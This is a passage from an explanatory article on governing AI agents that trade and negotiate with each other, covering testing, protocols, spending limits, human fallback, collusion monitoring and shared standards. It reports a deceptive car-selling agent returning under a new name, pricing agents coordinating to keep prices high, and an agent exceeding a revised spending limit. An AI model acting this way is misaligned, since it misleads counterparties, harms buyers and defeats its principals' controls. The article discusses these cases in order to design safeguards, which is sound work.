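That is only weak reassurance because, as Reid and colleagues note, public databases record AI failures only once they become public, and firms have reasons to keep quiet about the rest. If two agents fail to complete a sale, there may be no record that anyone would recognise as an incident. More information may come from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), it plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses.

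There have also been few opportunities for serious failures so far, at least in finance. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full used agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given any agent broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to execute trades or start payments. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England nevertheless says it expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly".

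### Testing with strangers before deployment

Marketplaces or regulators could require firms to test their agents with unfamiliar partners. The case for this is strong because experiments have repeatedly found that agents do worse with new partners than with the ones they trained with. A useful test would include agents from other developers and changes in costs and rules.

Firms may struggle to find realistic partners to test their agents with. Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm can build plausible counterparties itself, but they consider it better for several firms to test their agents together in a shared environment. Test results also go out of date, since a booking agent might pass a test alongside a handful of others and face dozens of new competitors six months later. A test can show that an agent is capable of something harmful, but it cannot prove that the agent will never do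 it.

Whether coordination with unfamiliar partners is desirable depends on the agent's job. A purchasing agent should be able to close good deals with unfamiliar sellers. But a pricing agent's ability to keep prices high with unfamiliar rivals is a warning sign, even though its owner would be pleased with the profits.

Competing pricing agents that meet repeatedly in a joint test, and learn from the results, become training partners, so they could learn the coordination that separate training would have prevented. A neutral operator could reduce this risk by freezing the agents' policies during the test and keeping each firm's results from its rivals.

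### Common protocols and shared norms

A transaction protocol is a set of rules for the messages that agents exchange. It can fix the currency, units and delivery terms, and require both agents to restate a deal before it becomes binding, as Reid and colleagues propose. For the milk, each agent might have to confirm "5,000 litres at 82 cents a litre, delivered on Tuesday", which would expose a disagreement about whether the price includes delivery.

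A rule requiring sellers to label their final offers and allow one more reply might have saved the original sale. Confirmation would not have, because the talks ended before there was anything to confirm. The maze experiments support such rules, since results improved a great deal when a capable model's opening message defined the terms. But a protocol can't determine how two firms should divide a gain, and it works only if both sides use it. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built with Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's tools may be unable to share infrastructure if those companies adopt different standards.

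Protocols can also establish who an agent works for. In January 2026, Mastercard launched an Australian service that lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase with the cardholder's authority. Services like this address the problem Barr described more directly than better bargaining would.

To enforce shared norms, a marketplace can suspend an agent that breaks an agreement or publish its record. This works only if the agent can't return under a new name, which the deceptive car seller in *Agent Bazaar* was able to do. Preventing this is hard when one person can run many agents, as already happens on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

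Written principles are cheaper than enforcement, but the evidence for them comes from language models that shared a goal.

### Limits on automated action and human fallback

The flash crash is the best evidence for automatic limits, because prices began to recover after a pause of only five seconds. But the separate pauses by individual firms removed buyers just when they were needed, so a halt works better when it stops everyone at once. Breeden said that the joint research on herding would also consider market-wide trading halts and "kill switches". Reid and colleagues point out that when agents trade across many websites, no operator has the power to stop them all.

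Spending limits and cooling-off periods help with individual mistakes. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a firm lets its agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal the firm no longer allows. A second check before closing would prevent this.

Such checks are less useful against harm that agents cause together. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found that checking each transaction separately could miss a coordinated scheme in a simulated exchange.

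The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has proposed that people approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set value, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). Breeden said that relying on a person to oversee all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

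How well people can step in when agents fail depends largely on how quickly the failure unfolds. A buyer who negotiates with a dairy once a week has time to phone the dairy if the agents fail. In a bank run that takes minutes, people can't respond in time, so cash reserves or automatic limits have to be in place beforehand. People also need to know that something has gone wrong. An alert for every failed negotiation is easy to set up, but it will not catch a negotiation that appears to succeed when the two agents have agreed to different things.

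### Watching how firms design pricing agents

Competition authorities usually look for contact between rivals. Pricing agents can coordinate without contact after deployment if their developers have already made them compatible. Rivals could do this by training their agents together, exchanging copies to train against, or buying from a supplier that trains all its customers' agents as a group.

Authorities could therefore ask who trained an agent, with which partners, and whether competitors use the same version. These questions are easier to answer than whether a table of prices contains a punishment strategy, which researchers still dispute. Firms also buy from the same supplier to save money, so a shared supplier does not prove collusion.

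Reid and colleagues also recommend that marketplaces monitor prices across all sellers for simultaneous rises. These can have innocent causes, such as an increase in the price of crude oil. The marketplace would have to make monitoring compulsory, because sellers profit from collusion and have no reason to report it.

### One standard or several

The argument for uniformity is that agents that share a standard misunderstand each other less. A small firm needs to support only one system, and an inspector needs to learn only one. Variety has no benefit where any rule will do as long as everyone follows it, such as which side of the road drivers pull over to for an ambulance.

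The argument for variety is that a flaw in a shared standard affects every agent that uses it. If every purchasing agent uses the same faulty rule, they all fail at once, and buyers have no working competitor to switch to. Similar agents may also withdraw deposits at the same time or all turn to the same supplier. Common formats can also help sellers collude by making rivals' prices easier to read and compare.

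A simple calculation shows how much the design matters. Suppose there are three equally popular standards and firms choose among them at random. Two firms can trade only if they share a working standard.

| Arrangement | Pairs that can trade normally | Pairs that can trade when one standard fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same standard | 100% | 0% |
| Each firm uses one of three | 33% | 22% |
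| Each firm supports two of three | 100% | 78% |

If every firm supports two of the three standards, any two firms will have at least one in common. Interruptions would be more frequent than with a single standard because any of the three could fail, but each would stop only 22% of pairs of firms. The average loss would therefore still be about a third lower if the standards were equally reliable. However, every firm would have to maintain two systems.

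Variety among agents makes simultaneous failure less likely, but it does not reliably prevent collusion or price swings. Markets that mixed different language models were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model, and the programs in the flash crash followed different rules.

The evidence therefore favours having agents share rules for what messages mean and who sent them, but differ in how they decide what to buy, sell or charge. Firms can agree that "82 cents" includes delivery without using the same model to decide whether 82 cents is a good price. Nobody has yet tested this combination in a large market, and it would not remove the risk that clearer prices help sellers collude.

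The underlying computer systems also have to vary, because three standards that run on one company's computers can all fail together. In the British survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships for cloud and computing services and 54% of those for access to AI models, according to Lewis Silkin. Firms described many of the cloud services as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.
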